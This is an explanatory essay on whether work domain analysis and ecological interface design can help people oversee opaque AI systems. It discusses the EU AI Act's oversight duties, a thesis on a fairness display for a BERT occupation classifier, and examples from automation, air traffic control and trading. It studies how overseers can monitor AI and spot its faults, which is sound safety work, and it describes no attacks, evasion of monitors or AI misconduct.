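# Whether work domain analysis can support human oversight of opaque AI systems

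## Work domain analysis and the problem of opaque AI

Work domain analysis is a method for describing a complex system by its constraints. A constraint is anything that limits what can or may happen, such as a physical law, a budget, a legal rule, or the capacity of a pump. The "work domain" is the system or environment that people act upon, regardless of who is acting or what task they are doing. Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark developed the ideas behind the method in the 1960s and 1970s while working on nuclear power safety, and the engineer Kim Vicente later extended them. Designers have used it mostly for control-room displays that help operators cope with unforeseen faults.

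People who supervise artificial intelligence also have to cope with unforeseen faults. Engineers know how a power plant works because they designed it from known physics, but nobody can yet explain the inside of a large neural network comparably well. Work domain analysis starts from knowledge of the system, so it is unclear whether it has much to offer people who supervise AI.

### Origins in accident research

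According to Naikar's review of the field, *Cognitive Work Analysis* (2011), Rasmussen's group first learned to build extremely reliable equipment but found that accidents still happened. The group then studied 29 cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport. Human error accounted for about three quarters of the accidents. The errors arose when workers met unfamiliar situations that the designers could not have anticipated and for which no procedure existed. In nearly all of these situations, the workers could have managed if they had known the actual state of the system.

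A field study of electronics technicians suggested what form that knowledge should take. Six technicians talked aloud while they looked for faults in eight types of instrument, and the researchers recorded 45 cases and analysed 30 in detail. From this and similar studies, including one at a conventional power plant, Rasmussen concluded that people shift spontaneously between thinking about what a system is for and what its physical parts are, and that they also move between the whole system and single components.

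Work domain analysis differs from task analysis, which describes the steps people take. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005) illustrates the difference with a house. An analyst who records tasks will note that the residents come in through the front door, but may never see them climb through a window when they forget their keys. An analyst who records the positions of the doors and windows covers both cases, and others that have not happened yet.

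### The abstraction hierarchy

The method's main tool is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, developed one for a simulated plant in which an operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to supply water from two reservoirs at 40 °C and 20 °C. Naikar and colleagues give the levels newer names that suit a hospital or an office as well as a plant.

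| Level | Newer name | In the reservoir plant |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Functional purposes | Meet the demand for water at the set temperature |
| Abstract function | Values and priority measures | Conservation of mass and energy: what flows in, what accumulates, what flows out |
| Generalised function | Purpose-related functions | Adding, heating, storing and removing water |
| Physical function | Object-related processes | Valves, pumps and heaters, with their settings |
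| Physical form | Physical objects | Layout and appearance of the same components |

Means-ends links connect the levels. An item's links to the level below show how the plant achieves it, and its links to the level above show why the plant needs it. The heater supplies heat, which the plant needs to keep its energy in balance and so reach the set temperature. One function can have several means. Either of two feedwater streams can fill either reservoir, so an operator who finds a blocked pump in one stream can see that the other will work instead. The links describe structure rather than actions, so they would include a furnace as a means of warmth but not the act of lighting it.

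The links also show side effects. The temperature of a reservoir depends on its energy content *E* and its volume *V*:

*T* = *E* / (*V* × *ρ* × *c*)

where *ρ* is the density of water and *c* its specific heat capacity. Temperature is therefore tied to both the energy balance and the mass balance, while volume is tied to the mass balance alone. Changing the volume can upset the temperature, but changing the heat does nothing to the volume, so it pays to settle the volume first. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment with a similar system in which most participants had caught on to this after 12 trials.

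A fault spreads upwards through the hierarchy. A leak disturbs the storage of water, then the mass and energy balances, and finally the purpose of the plant. An operator who notices a problem at the top can follow the links down towards its source and ignore anything unconnected to it.

The hierarchy describes how the system works and what one must know to do the work, but "not how to perform the work and by whom", as Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues put it in *Ecological interface design* (2017), a study of air traffic control. So in principle, the same description applies when a machine replaces the human operator.

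### Turning the hierarchy into a display

Traditional control rooms had one indicator for each sensor and left the operator to combine the readings. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to tying one's shoes by typing commands to a pair of robot arms while watching 15 meters that show the coordinates of the laces, the arms and the shoe. Rasmussen and Lind had already proposed in *Coping with Complexity* (1981) that a computer should combine plant measurements into information at several levels of abstraction. Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen set out at the end of the 1980s, turned this proposal into a design method. The resulting display is meant to let people see the constraints of the work domain directly.

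The method has three principles. Designers take the display's content from the abstraction hierarchy. They draw the constraints as shapes, so that relations between quantities appear as relations between lines. They also let operators act directly on the display, for instance by dragging a marker to open a valve.

A single tank is enough to show how this works. Suppose that 5 litres of water flow in every second and 3 flow out. Mass is conserved, so the contents must grow by 2 litres a second:

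change in volume = inflow − outflow = 5 − 3 = 2 litres per second

Now suppose that the level gauge is steady. Each instrument looks normal by itself, so an operator with three separate dials might see nothing wrong. But taken together, the readings mean that either 2 litres a second are leaking out by a route that no meter covers, or one of the instruments is faulty.

Vicente and Rasmussen's display shows the conflict with a funnel-like shape. The width at the top shows the inflow, the width at the bottom shows the outflow, and the slope of the line between them shows how fast the level should be changing. When the inflow is 5 and the outflow is 3, the slope indicates that the level should be rising, but the level displayed next to it is not.

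The law helps the operator find the cause, although it does not identify it on its own. If the operator shuts the inlet, a stuck gauge will still not move. If the inlet meter was reading too high and the true inflow was only 3 litres a second, the level will fall by 3 litres a second. If the tank is leaking, the level will fall by about 5 litres a second, 3 through the outlet and 2 through the leak. It would also fall by 5 if the outlet meter was reading too low. Shutting the outlet as well would distinguish these last two faults, because only a leaking tank would keep emptying.

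The designer needed to know only that water does not appear or vanish. Nobody had to foresee these faults, because each one makes the readings, taken together, break that law. Vicente and Rasmussen base their argument about abnormal situations on the fact that mass and energy are conserved whatever has gone wrong.

Experiments broadly support the approach. In Naikar's review, ecological displays generally led to better performance than existing displays on complex or non-routine tasks, and did not worsen it on routine ones. The advantage remained when both displays showed their information as plain text and numbers, so at least part of it came from the content, not just the graphics. Most of this evidence concerns process control. The other fields Naikar lists, including medicine, aviation and military command, had only one or two controlled tests each.

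### Causal and intentional constraints

Most workplaces have no equivalent of the mass balance. Rasmussen distinguished causal systems from intentional ones, and examined the difference in relation to the abstraction hierarchy in *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management* (1985). Naikar and colleagues describe causal constraints as resting on physical laws, and intentional constraints as resting on social laws, conventions and values, such as an organisation's objectives or rules of conduct. Real systems fall on a scale between the two, with a process plant near the causal end and a university near the intentional end. Where a system falls also depends on the purpose of the analysis. A house is mainly causal to someone studying how it provides shelter, and mainly intentional to someone studying the wellbeing of the family in it.

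Their example of an intentional constraint is a household that aims to spend less than it earns. It earns $500 a week and spends $450, and one member is considering a hobby that costs $100. Anyone who knows the aim and the figures can predict that this person will probably decide against it. But the person can still take it up, and the household will then overspend by $50 a week. Naikar's later review describes the distinction as one between constraints on what behaviour is possible and constraints on what behaviour is acceptable.

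This affects what a supervisor can infer. If instrument readings conflict with a physical law, the operator's picture of the plant must be wrong somewhere, but an account book that conflicts with a budget may be accurate, because somebody may have overspent. Supervisors want to see overspending, so rules and policies are worth displaying, but they support weaker inferences than physical laws do. An operator can calculate the size of a leak from the mass balance, but nobody can work out from a budget what a person spent.

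### What makes an AI system opaque

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It first turns an input, such as a passage of text, into numbers. Each layer then multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, and the last layer produces the output. Anyone who has the model file can read every weight and rerun the whole calculation. Large language models have billions of weights, but that is only part of why they are hard to understand.

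The larger part of the problem is that no one assigned functions to a neural network's weights. A valve in a plant has a known function because an engineer put it there for a reason. Engineers choose a neural network's general layout and training method, but an automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights towards values that give better outputs. This procedure leaves no record of what any group of weights does.

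Developers know the bottom level of the abstraction hierarchy completely, and at the top they can state what they want the system to do. The functions in between and the means-ends links are largely missing. There is also no established counterpart to the mass balance, which would be a law that links the numbers inside the network to the soundness of its answers and that a faulty answer would visibly break. In this sense, an AI system is opaque when people can observe its behaviour but do not know its internal functions well enough to explain or predict that behaviour. Opacity is different from secrecy, because a model remains just as opaque after a company publishes all its weights.

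Language-model agents add to the difficulty. A language model by itself produces text, while an agent uses one to pursue a task over many steps, with tools such as databases, browsers and program code. An agent that handles complaints for a shop might read a customer's message, look up the order, check the refund policy, send the money and write a reply. Its mistakes can have effects outside the conversation before anyone reads it, and an early error, such as looking up the wrong order, carries over into every later step. The tasks are also open-ended. Two complaints may lead the agent to take quite different steps, so its designers cannot list in advance the sequences that a supervisor should expect. Rasmussen found the same problem with written procedures in his accident studies.

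### What human oversight demands

Human oversight means monitoring an AI system with the knowledge, authority and time to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that an organisation must assign to particular people and train them to do. Those people need enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control for the intervention to have an effect. If the organisation makes them responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm, it creates only an illusion of control.

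The same framework distinguishes three degrees of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person has to notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. In what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, the person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, ideally so that the two together do better than either would alone. For a radiologist whose software flags possible bleeding in brain scans, synergy means catching the haemorrhages the software misses without overruling it when it is right.

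In the European Union, oversight of some systems is becoming a legal duty. The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and its Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as amended to July 2026, lists what the overseers must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

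- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

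Under a companion provision, deployers (the organisations that use such a system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026), but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it.

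Article 14 requires that people be able to detect unexpected performance, but not that anyone explain what happens inside a neural network. To detect unexpected performance, people need a standard for what to expect. For the operator of the tank, that standard is the conservation of mass.

### Three proposals

There are three proposals for how work domain analysis might supply such a standard for an AI system whose internal workings are largely unknown. They differ in what they treat as the work domain.

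- **Model the AI system.** Analysts would describe the AI system itself at the five levels, from its purpose down to its data, software and hardware, so that overseers could trace a bad output to its source.
- **Model the environment.** Analysts would leave the network closed and describe the accounts, records, physical processes and rules on which the AI system acts, so that overseers could check its actions against constraints that people already understand.
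- **Model the organisation.** Analysts would describe the whole organisation around the AI system, including its staff, procedures and goals, to establish who can notice a failure and who has the means to correct it.

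## The case for modelling the AI system itself

Work domain analysis traditionally describes what people act on and leaves out the automatic devices that act alongside them. *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis* (Mazaeva and Bisantz, 2007) points out that operators often have trouble with the automation itself, and gives the automation its own abstraction hierarchy. If this approach works for ordinary automation, it might also work for AI.

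### The camera

Mazaeva and Bisantz modelled an example camera and its automated components as separate systems, each with its own hierarchy. A photographer who collects cameras checked how they had broken the camera down. Mazaeva and Bisantz also described the automation with a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps from noticing that something needs doing to doing it.

The hierarchies showed which subsystems and components the automation uses for control, and how these support its functions and purposes. The decision ladder showed how the user's actions and the automatic ones interleave to complete a task. Mazaeva and Bisantz concluded that operators need the information in the hierarchies, and that task analysis alone would not normally supply it.

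Automatic exposure in cameras illustrates the difference. A simple light meter measures the average brightness of the scene, and the camera sets the shutter time so that the average comes out mid-grey. If someone stands in front of a window that fills most of the picture and is ten times as bright as their face, the camera sets the exposure for the window and the face comes out far too dark. On a decision ladder nothing has gone wrong, because the meter read the light, the camera chose a shutter time and the photographer pressed the button. A hierarchy would link the meter to its function, measuring average brightness, and link that function to the purpose of exposing the subject well. This would make it clear that measuring average brightness serves the purpose only if the subject is about as bright as its surroundings. A photographer who knows this can also predict that a skier on a snowfield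 will come out too dark.

A similar argument supports modelling the AI system itself. Some faults are invisible in the environment because each wrong output looks acceptable there. Suppose a recruitment platform uses software to sort biographies by occupation, and the software recognises female fashion models far more reliably than male ones. A mislabelled biography breaks no physical law or platform rule. The fault is a pattern across many outputs, and to find it an overseer must know how well the software performs for different groups. To correct it, someone must also know what data the software was trained on and which features of a biography affect its output. Article 14 of the AI Act also supports modelling the system, since it calls for overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations.

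Even well-understood automation can be hard to fit into a hierarchy. In *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, Amelink tried to model the Total Energy Control System, an automatic flight control system based on managing an aircraft's energy. Height and speed are both forms of energy. The engines add energy, and the elevator (the control surface that tilts the nose up or down) trades one form for the other. The system was therefore based on something close to the tank's mass balance. Yet Amelink found that a useful representation "was not straightforward" and had to search for a suitable interpretation of the levels. Zhang's analysis of automated driving (2024) instead modelled manual driving first and then added the automation to that model.

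Engineers had designed all of these systems function by function. A neural network is a harder test.

### A hierarchy for a text classifier

Obolonkova's (2025) master's thesis at Auckland University of Technology, *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms*, applied work domain analysis to a system built on BERT, a neural network that represents each word of a text based on the words around it. Obolonkova took a ready-made version of BERT, added a layer that classifies texts into 28 occupations, and trained it on 10,000 short biographies. The system classified 81% of another 10,000 biographies correctly.

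The sample kept the uneven mix of the dataset it came from. The test set had 2,927 professors but only 31 interior designers, and 97 of its 103 dietitians were women. Overall accuracy was almost the same for women (82%) and men (81%), but the two differed widely within occupations.

The intended user is a human resources specialist who reviews the classifier's results. Nobody can check thousands of biographies one at a time, so the system has to summarise them. The hierarchy has separate branches for fairness and explanation.

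| Level | Fairness | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Transparency of the AI system | Transparency of the AI system |
| Values and priority measures | Fairness | Explainability |
| Purpose-related functions | Sorting imbalances into types of alert | Making the classifier's reasoning traceable |
| Object-related processes | Comparing group sizes and accuracy | Scoring explanations and checking the importance of words |
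| Physical objects | Head counts, occupation labels, gender labels | Texts and the contribution of each word |

At the bottom are the data that a machine-learning engineer handles. One level up, the system calculates whether women and men are equally represented and equally well served. Obolonkova begins with statistical parity, a standard definition of fairness under which a decision must be equally common in every group:

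P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *b*)

Here *Y* = 1 means that the person receives the decision, and *A* is the group. This definition does not suit the task well. In the test set 9% of the women and less than 1% of the men were nurses, so a classifier that made no mistakes would violate it. In practice Obolonkova uses two ratios:

gender imbalance = *N*₁ / *N*₂

accuracy difference = *A*₁ / *A*₂

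*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the accuracies for those groups. An occupation counts as fair if both ratios lie between 1 − *t* and 1 + *t*. The organisation chooses the tolerance *t* and may set a different one for each ratio.

Accuracy is measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most members of an occupation and seldom puts other people in it. For the occupation "model", the F1 score was 0.53 for men and 0.83 for women, a ratio of 0.64. There were 36 men and 166 women, a ratio of 0.22. With a tolerance of 0.2, both ratios are out of bounds. For physicians, the ratios are 0.91 and 1.00, both within bounds.

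At the next level, the system sorts each occupation into one of six categories. One is regular, and the other five raise an alert for too many or too few members of one group, for accuracy that favours one group or the other, or for both kinds of imbalance. These alerts serve the value of fairness, which serves transparency. An overseer can also go down the hierarchy, from an alert about models to the counts and scores behind it and then to single biographies.

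### The contrastivity score

The explanation branch depends on SHAP, a technique based on game theory that divides a prediction among the words of the text. A word's contribution is positive if it pushed the classifier towards the chosen label and negative if it pushed the classifier away from it. In one of Obolonkova's examples, the classifier labelled an economist a professor. The word "Professor" contributed 0.13, and two occurrences of "economics" contributed about 0.05 each. The ten largest positive contributions also included the word "of", a comma and a full stop.

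People often explain an event by contrasting it with something that could have happened instead. Obolonkova's contrastivity score applies this idea to SHAP by comparing the evidence for a label with the evidence against it. *P* is the sum of the positive contributions, and *N* is the size of the negative ones:

contrastivity = *P* / (1 + *N*) if *P* is larger than *N*

contrastivity = *N* / (1 + *P*) otherwise

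If *P* = 0.9 and *N* = 0.1, the score is 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.82. Most biographies in the test scored between 0.8 and 1.0.

The thesis is inconsistent about what a high score means. One passage describes a score of 1 as "perfect balance", but the formula gives 1 when the evidence is completely one-sided (*P* = 1 and *N* = 0). Evenly matched evidence, with *P* and *N* both at 0.5, scores only 0.33. Elsewhere Obolonkova treats a high score as a sign that an explanation clearly separates the chosen occupation from the alternatives, which fits the formula better.

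A high score is also weak evidence of good reasoning. SHAP contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction. When hardly anything counts against a label, *N* is close to zero and the score is close to that difference. The score then mostly reflects how strongly the classifier favoured the label, which can be just as high when the label is wrong.

### How well the score detected bias

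Obolonkova then tested whether the average score differed between women and men in each occupation. The idea was that weaker explanations for one gender might reveal unfair treatment. Unlike accuracy, contrastivity can be calculated without knowing the right answers. If it tracked accuracy well, it could warn of bias in everyday use, provided that the platform knew people's gender.

The difference in contrastivity was statistically significant at the 5% level in the first six occupations in this table. The other four had large accuracy gaps but no significant difference in contrastivity.

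| Occupation | Women / men in the test set | F1 for women | F1 for men | *p*-value for contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 166 / 36 | 0.83 | 0.53 | below 0.001 |
| Teacher | 261 / 164 | 0.69 | 0.53 | below 0.001 |
| Physician | 531 / 532 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| Rapper | 6 / 31 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.004 |
| Pastor | 19 / 57 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.043 |
| Nurse | 418 / 41 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.044 |
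| Surgeon | 47 / 311 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.085 |
| Accountant | 44 / 88 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.115 |
| Dietitian | 97 / 6 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.130 |
| DJ | 5 / 30 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.396 |

Obolonkova reports that the score correctly flagged 66.7% of the classes with an accuracy bias, but does not give the count behind this figure. The thesis lists eight occupations with a marked accuracy gap, which are all those in the table except physicians and nurses. The score flagged six occupations, four of which are on this list. Those four are half of the listed occupations but two thirds of the flagged ones, so the reported percentage may be the share of flags that were correct, not the share of biased occupations that the score flagged.

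Obolonkova calls only one alarm false, the one about physicians. The test set had almost equal numbers of women and men, and the thesis reports an accuracy gap of only 3%. But its tables give F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.80, a gap of 0.08, and a later chapter treats a gap of 0.07 or more as meaningful. By that standard, the alarms about physicians and nurses were both justified. However, the same standard brings the number of occupations with a gap to twelve, and the score again found only half of them.

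The test missed the largest gap, for dietitians, because there were only six men to compare with the women. Obolonkova acknowledges that small groups weaken the test. This is a serious limitation for an overseer, since a classifier is likely to do badly on groups with few examples in its training data. Also, with 28 separate tests at the 5% level, one or two would be significant by chance even if contrastivity never differed between women and men.

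### The display

Obolonkova turned the hierarchy into a display by adapting the Risk Mapper, a chart for analysing financial risk. Each occupation is a point, placed horizontally by its ratio of men to women and vertically by the gap between their F1 scores. Dashed lines mark the tolerances, so fair occupations cluster in one region and the others stand out. Colours and shapes distinguish the types of imbalance, and a bold outline marks occupations with a significant difference in contrastivity. An overseer can select a suspicious point to open a second view with individual biographies. There a gauge shows the contrastivity score, and red, amber and green bands sort passages of text by the strength of the explanation.

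The display follows ecological interface design by showing relations between quantities as positions on the screen, but it can show only the relations that the designer chose. The classifier recognised none of the 45 paralegals in the test set, so its F1 score was zero for both women and men. This puts paralegals at the same point on the vertical axis as a perfectly fair occupation. They stand out only because far more of them were women than men, and with equal numbers the display would not have distinguished this complete failure from fairness.

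Obolonkova checked the display against published principles of perception and display design, but left experiments with users to future work. It is therefore unknown whether the display would help a recruiter notice bias or make better decisions about it.

### The network and the pipeline around it

The camera and the classifier differ in what the analysts could model. Mazaeva and Bisantz described parts inside the camera's automation, each with a known function. The functions that Obolonkova describes all belong to the pipeline around BERT rather than to parts of BERT itself. That pipeline consists of the input data, the output labels, and the calculations that people perform on both. Obolonkova compares the hierarchy to the beach in a parable about an ant, whose winding path reflects the ground it crosses.

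One way to tell the two kinds of model apart is to imagine replacing the component. Giving the camera a meter that measured only the centre of the picture would mean the camera's hierarchy had to change, because a different function would then connect the meter to the purpose. Obolonkova could have replaced BERT with an entirely different classifier and kept the same hierarchy, although the scores would have changed.

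SHAP does not close this gap, although its results can look like a view inside the network. In the form used here, it removes or masks words in the text and records how the output changes. It will therefore assign words the same contributions for any two networks that respond identically to every text, however different their internal workings. Obolonkova accepts that the explanations show associations, not causes.

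The mass balance exposes faults only because separate instruments can disagree. SHAP contributions must also add up to a fixed total, but SHAP derives them from the classifier's own output so that they always do, whether the classifier is right or wrong. Their sum therefore cannot expose a mistake, and the rule does not supply the missing counterpart of the mass balance. The alerts in Obolonkova's system come from the tolerances, which are intentional constraints. When an occupation falls outside them, an overseer learns that the classifier has failed to meet a fairness standard that somebody set, but not what in the network caused the failure.

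There appears to be no published abstraction hierarchy of a neural network's own mechanisms, or of a language-model agent. Some related work comes close. Dikmen, in *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used work domain analysis to improve AI explanations in credit approval and investing, but the knowledge this added was about finance. Pieri, Baryannis and Papadakis, in *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability*, arranged the parts and properties of AI systems in a hierarchy that includes an entry for a model's "inner working", but they were classifying what an explanation might cover and did not identify the function of each part in a particular network. *Reducing Diversity to Generate Hierarchical Archetypes* (2024), on how machines might form abstractions, mentions Rasmussen's hierarchy as the closest earlier idea but sets it aside as too specific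 to process control.

Such a hierarchy may still be possible despite the lack of an example, but researchers would have to guess at its middle levels unless they can find out what the parts of the network do.

A model of the pipeline can still help an overseer trace faults that come from the data. The classifier's poor results for male dietitians may well come from a shortage of examples, which the overseer can see in the counts. The results for teachers are harder to explain. The test set included 261 female and 164 male teachers, so neither group was small, yet the F1 score was 0.69 for women and 0.53 for men. Obolonkova suspects that gaps of this kind may come from something in how biographies describe women. An overseer cannot confirm or rule this out from the counts, and the word contributions show only what the classifier responded to, not why.

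The same limit would apply to an agent that handles customer complaints for a shop. Engineers designed the software around the language model, including the agent's access to orders, its spending limit and its log of actions, so an analyst could model these parts as fully as they could model a camera. If the agent refunded the wrong amount because a search had returned the wrong order, an overseer could follow the means-ends links to the search. If the search had returned the right order, the overseer could trace the error only as far as the language model.

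## The case for modelling the agent's task environment

The proposal to model the task environment relies on overseers being able to see what a language model acts on, even when they cannot see inside the model. For example, a shop's complaints agent deals with orders, parcels, bank payments and a refund policy, all of which people understood long before shops used AI agents.

### The ant on the beach

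The best-known argument for looking at an agent's surroundings comes from the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Psychology of Thinking* (1981), he considers an ant making its way home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep slope at an angle and walks round a pebble, tracing a jagged path that is hard to describe. The path's complexity comes from the beach, because the ant has only a rough idea of where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Another small creature with a home in the same spot might take much the same route.

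Simon then imagines a mechanical ant with a few simple rules, such as going round anything it cannot cross. It might behave much like the real one, although it is made of machinery rather than cells. Simon presents this as an empirical hypothesis, to be tested by whether a few simple properties of the ant, together with the shape of the beach, can account for its behaviour. The ant's microscopic complexity may be largely irrelevant to its route.

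A neural network is also very complex when examined weight by weight. If Simon's hypothesis holds for language-model agents, an overseer could explain much of what an agent does from its goal and its surroundings. For example, a shop's agent might search one database for some customers and two for others. This would look erratic to an overseer who didn't know that the shop keeps orders more than a year old in a separate archive.

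However, Simon expects behaviour to reflect the environment only to the extent that the creature adapts to it effectively. The beach does not explain the path of an ant that is sick or heading somewhere unexpected, and overseers care most about agents that have gone wrong. Simon also extends the hypothesis to human thinking, but he counts a person's memory as part of the environment. A language model's nearest equivalent is what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. On Simon's view, part of the model's environment would therefore be inside the network, where the overseer cannot see it.

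### One description for human and machine

Amelink's Delft dissertation, *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, applies the parable to automation. It starts from a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1982. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to monitor the machine. Nobody can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly. At most, the operator can judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable.

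To support that judgement, Amelink excludes the human operator and the automation that engineers are still designing from the work domain. Amelink counts existing automation as a fixed part of the domain, because leaving out every automatic device would be impractical for modern vehicles. A car may depend on a computer to control its fuel injection, and an engineer designing a cruise control would treat that computer as part of the car. By the same reasoning, an analyst could treat a shop's payment software as part of the domain and leave out the language model.

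Amelink's central hypothesis is that people and automation work together effectively if both base their reasoning and actions on a shared domain representation. Engineers design the automation to stay within the domain's constraints, and the operator uses those constraints to understand, predict and verify what the automation does. The operator and the automation can then work together even if they reason in entirely different ways.

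Automation also adds its own constraints, which Amelink advises designers to minimise and make visible. To show why, the dissertation opens with the crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 on its approach to Amsterdam in February 2009, after one of its radio altimeters failed. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the crew had no information about how this failure affected the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically. Speed and height are enough to show that an aircraft is flying too slowly, but to understand why the engines were not responding, the pilots would also have had to know that the autothrottle relied on that altimeter.

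Only part of this idea applies to language models. A developer can give an agent the same order records that the overseer sees, but nobody can confirm that the network bases its reasoning on them. The overseer's part is easier to apply, because it requires only a description of the domain.

Amelink's argument is theoretical, with no experimental evaluation, and it assumes that the automation works properly. An operator needs that assumption to predict behaviour, since an autopilot can be relied on to avoid a mountain only if it works. The operator does not need it to check behaviour afterwards, because the same distance from a mountain is too close whether or not the autopilot works. For opaque AI, the case for modelling the environment is therefore much stronger for checking behaviour than for predicting it.

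The analyst must also decide how much of the domain to describe at once. For a system that controls several small drones from a laptop, Amelink's dissertation gives each layer of control its own abstraction hierarchy, from keeping one aircraft in the air up to a joint mission. Whatever engineers automate in one layer becomes part of the domain for the layers above. But in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (2018), van Paassen, Borst and colleagues point out that automation does not always start with the lowest layer and work up. A car's navigation device works out the turns, while the driver steers, which is a lower layer, and chooses the destination, which is a higher one. They therefore propose organising the analysis by time span. This suits a shop's agent too, since a refund takes seconds, a budget may cover a day, and a return can take weeks.

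### Judging a decision without knowing the reasons

Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014), in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, argued that good displays become more important as automation takes over more of the work, because the remaining human task is to judge decisions that a computer has already made or proposed. If a display shows the constraints of the domain, a supervisor can see what options the computer had, why it might have chosen one of them, and whether that choice was acceptable.

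Air traffic control offers a simple illustration. Suppose that two aircraft at the same height are approaching a crossing point at right angles. Each is 40 nautical miles away and flying at 480 knots, so both will arrive in five minutes. A computer advises the controller to slow one of them to 450 knots. If the aircraft changes speed at once, the smallest distance between the two will be:

*d* = *D* × (*v*₁ − *v*₂) / √(*v*₁² + *v*₂²) = 40 × 30 / √(480² + 450²) ≈ 1.8 nautical miles

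where *D* is the distance to the crossing point and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two speeds. Controllers must normally keep aircraft at the same height at least 5 nautical miles apart, so the advice is unsafe. The controller can reject it without knowing whether the computer used the wrong position, contained a programming error or ran a neural network. The same calculation shows that slowing the aircraft to 400 knots would be enough, which gives the controller a way to judge the next suggestion as well.

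Van Paassen's group designed a cockpit display that draws the aircraft's speed and heading as an arrow. It also marks the aircraft's minimum and maximum speeds and shades every combination of speed and heading that would bring the aircraft too close to other traffic. If the tip of the arrow lies in a shaded zone, there is a conflict. The group contrasts this with "command" displays, which present a solution but not the structure of the problem. A pilot with a command display can obey or refuse, but has little basis for choosing. In the group's experiments, pilots said they preferred the extra insight.

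A different approach is agent transparency, showing people how the automated system reaches its decisions. Berning (2021), in *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, warns that designers who start from the algorithm may show too much unnecessary information. Berning instead started with a display of the constraints on rerouting aircraft, then added the constraints that guided a path-planning algorithm. Starting with the domain lets designers judge which details of the algorithm are relevant, because a detail matters only if it affects what happens to the aircraft.

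Berning could add this second layer because the algorithm was open to inspection. It searched a grid, and its designers knew the cell size and the separation it required between aircraft. For a language-model agent, designers could show the limits that engineers had built around the model, such as a maximum payment, but not the constraints that guide the network itself. Apart from these engineered limits, they would have only the first layer, which Berning treats as the foundation.

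*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) also recommends ecological interface design, with consistent links between the constraints of the work domain and the cues on the screen, but it mainly addresses how AI tools can disrupt people's work and make them less productive. A programming assistant raises some of the same design questions as an agent that spends a company's money. However, a programmer normally sees each piece of code before using it, while the agent may have paid hundreds of customers before anyone checks the payments.

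### Automated trading

Financial markets are closer to that situation, since algorithms can place orders faster than anyone can review them. In 2017, two researchers at the University of Waterloo published a model of automated trading that separates the domain from the automation. They first built a base hierarchy of trading that contains no automation, then added a layer that marks which functions the human trader performs and which the algorithm performs.

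They applied this to two trading systems. In basket trading, which has little automation, a trader wants to hold a set of securities in certain proportions. An algorithm sorts market data and prepares a batch of orders, but the trader decides whether to submit them, typically a few times a day. In trend-following trading, which is highly automated, the algorithm monitors prices and places orders by itself.

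| Level | Base hierarchy | Basket trading | Trend-following trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Making a profit; obeying laws and market rules | Trader | Algorithm seeks profit; trader handles compliance |
| Abstract function | Balancing gains and losses; supply and demand; flow of capital; ethics and law | Trader | Algorithm balances gains and losses; trader handles ethics and law |
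| Generalised function | Buying, selling, obtaining market information, planning strategies | Both | Both |
| Physical function | Exchanges, securities, orders, accounts | Both | Both |
| Physical form | Prices, volumes, costs, times | Both | Both |

The two kinds of trading differ mainly at the top of the work domain model. In basket trading, the algorithm only helps with the lower levels, whereas in trend-following trading it is also used to pursue profit and weigh gains against losses. A designer can use this difference to work out where a trader may lose track of events and what a display should therefore show.

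In the researchers' example, a trend-following algorithm buys a stock when its average price over 50 days rises above its average over 200 days and another indicator suggests that the stock is unusually cheap. It buys in ten rounds of 400 to 800 shares, or 4,000 to 8,000 in all. The trader can stop the algorithm but cannot change its criteria while it is running. If a bug produces the wrong order quantities or buyers and sellers suddenly disappear, the trader has to work out what has happened and whether the exchange has already processed the orders.

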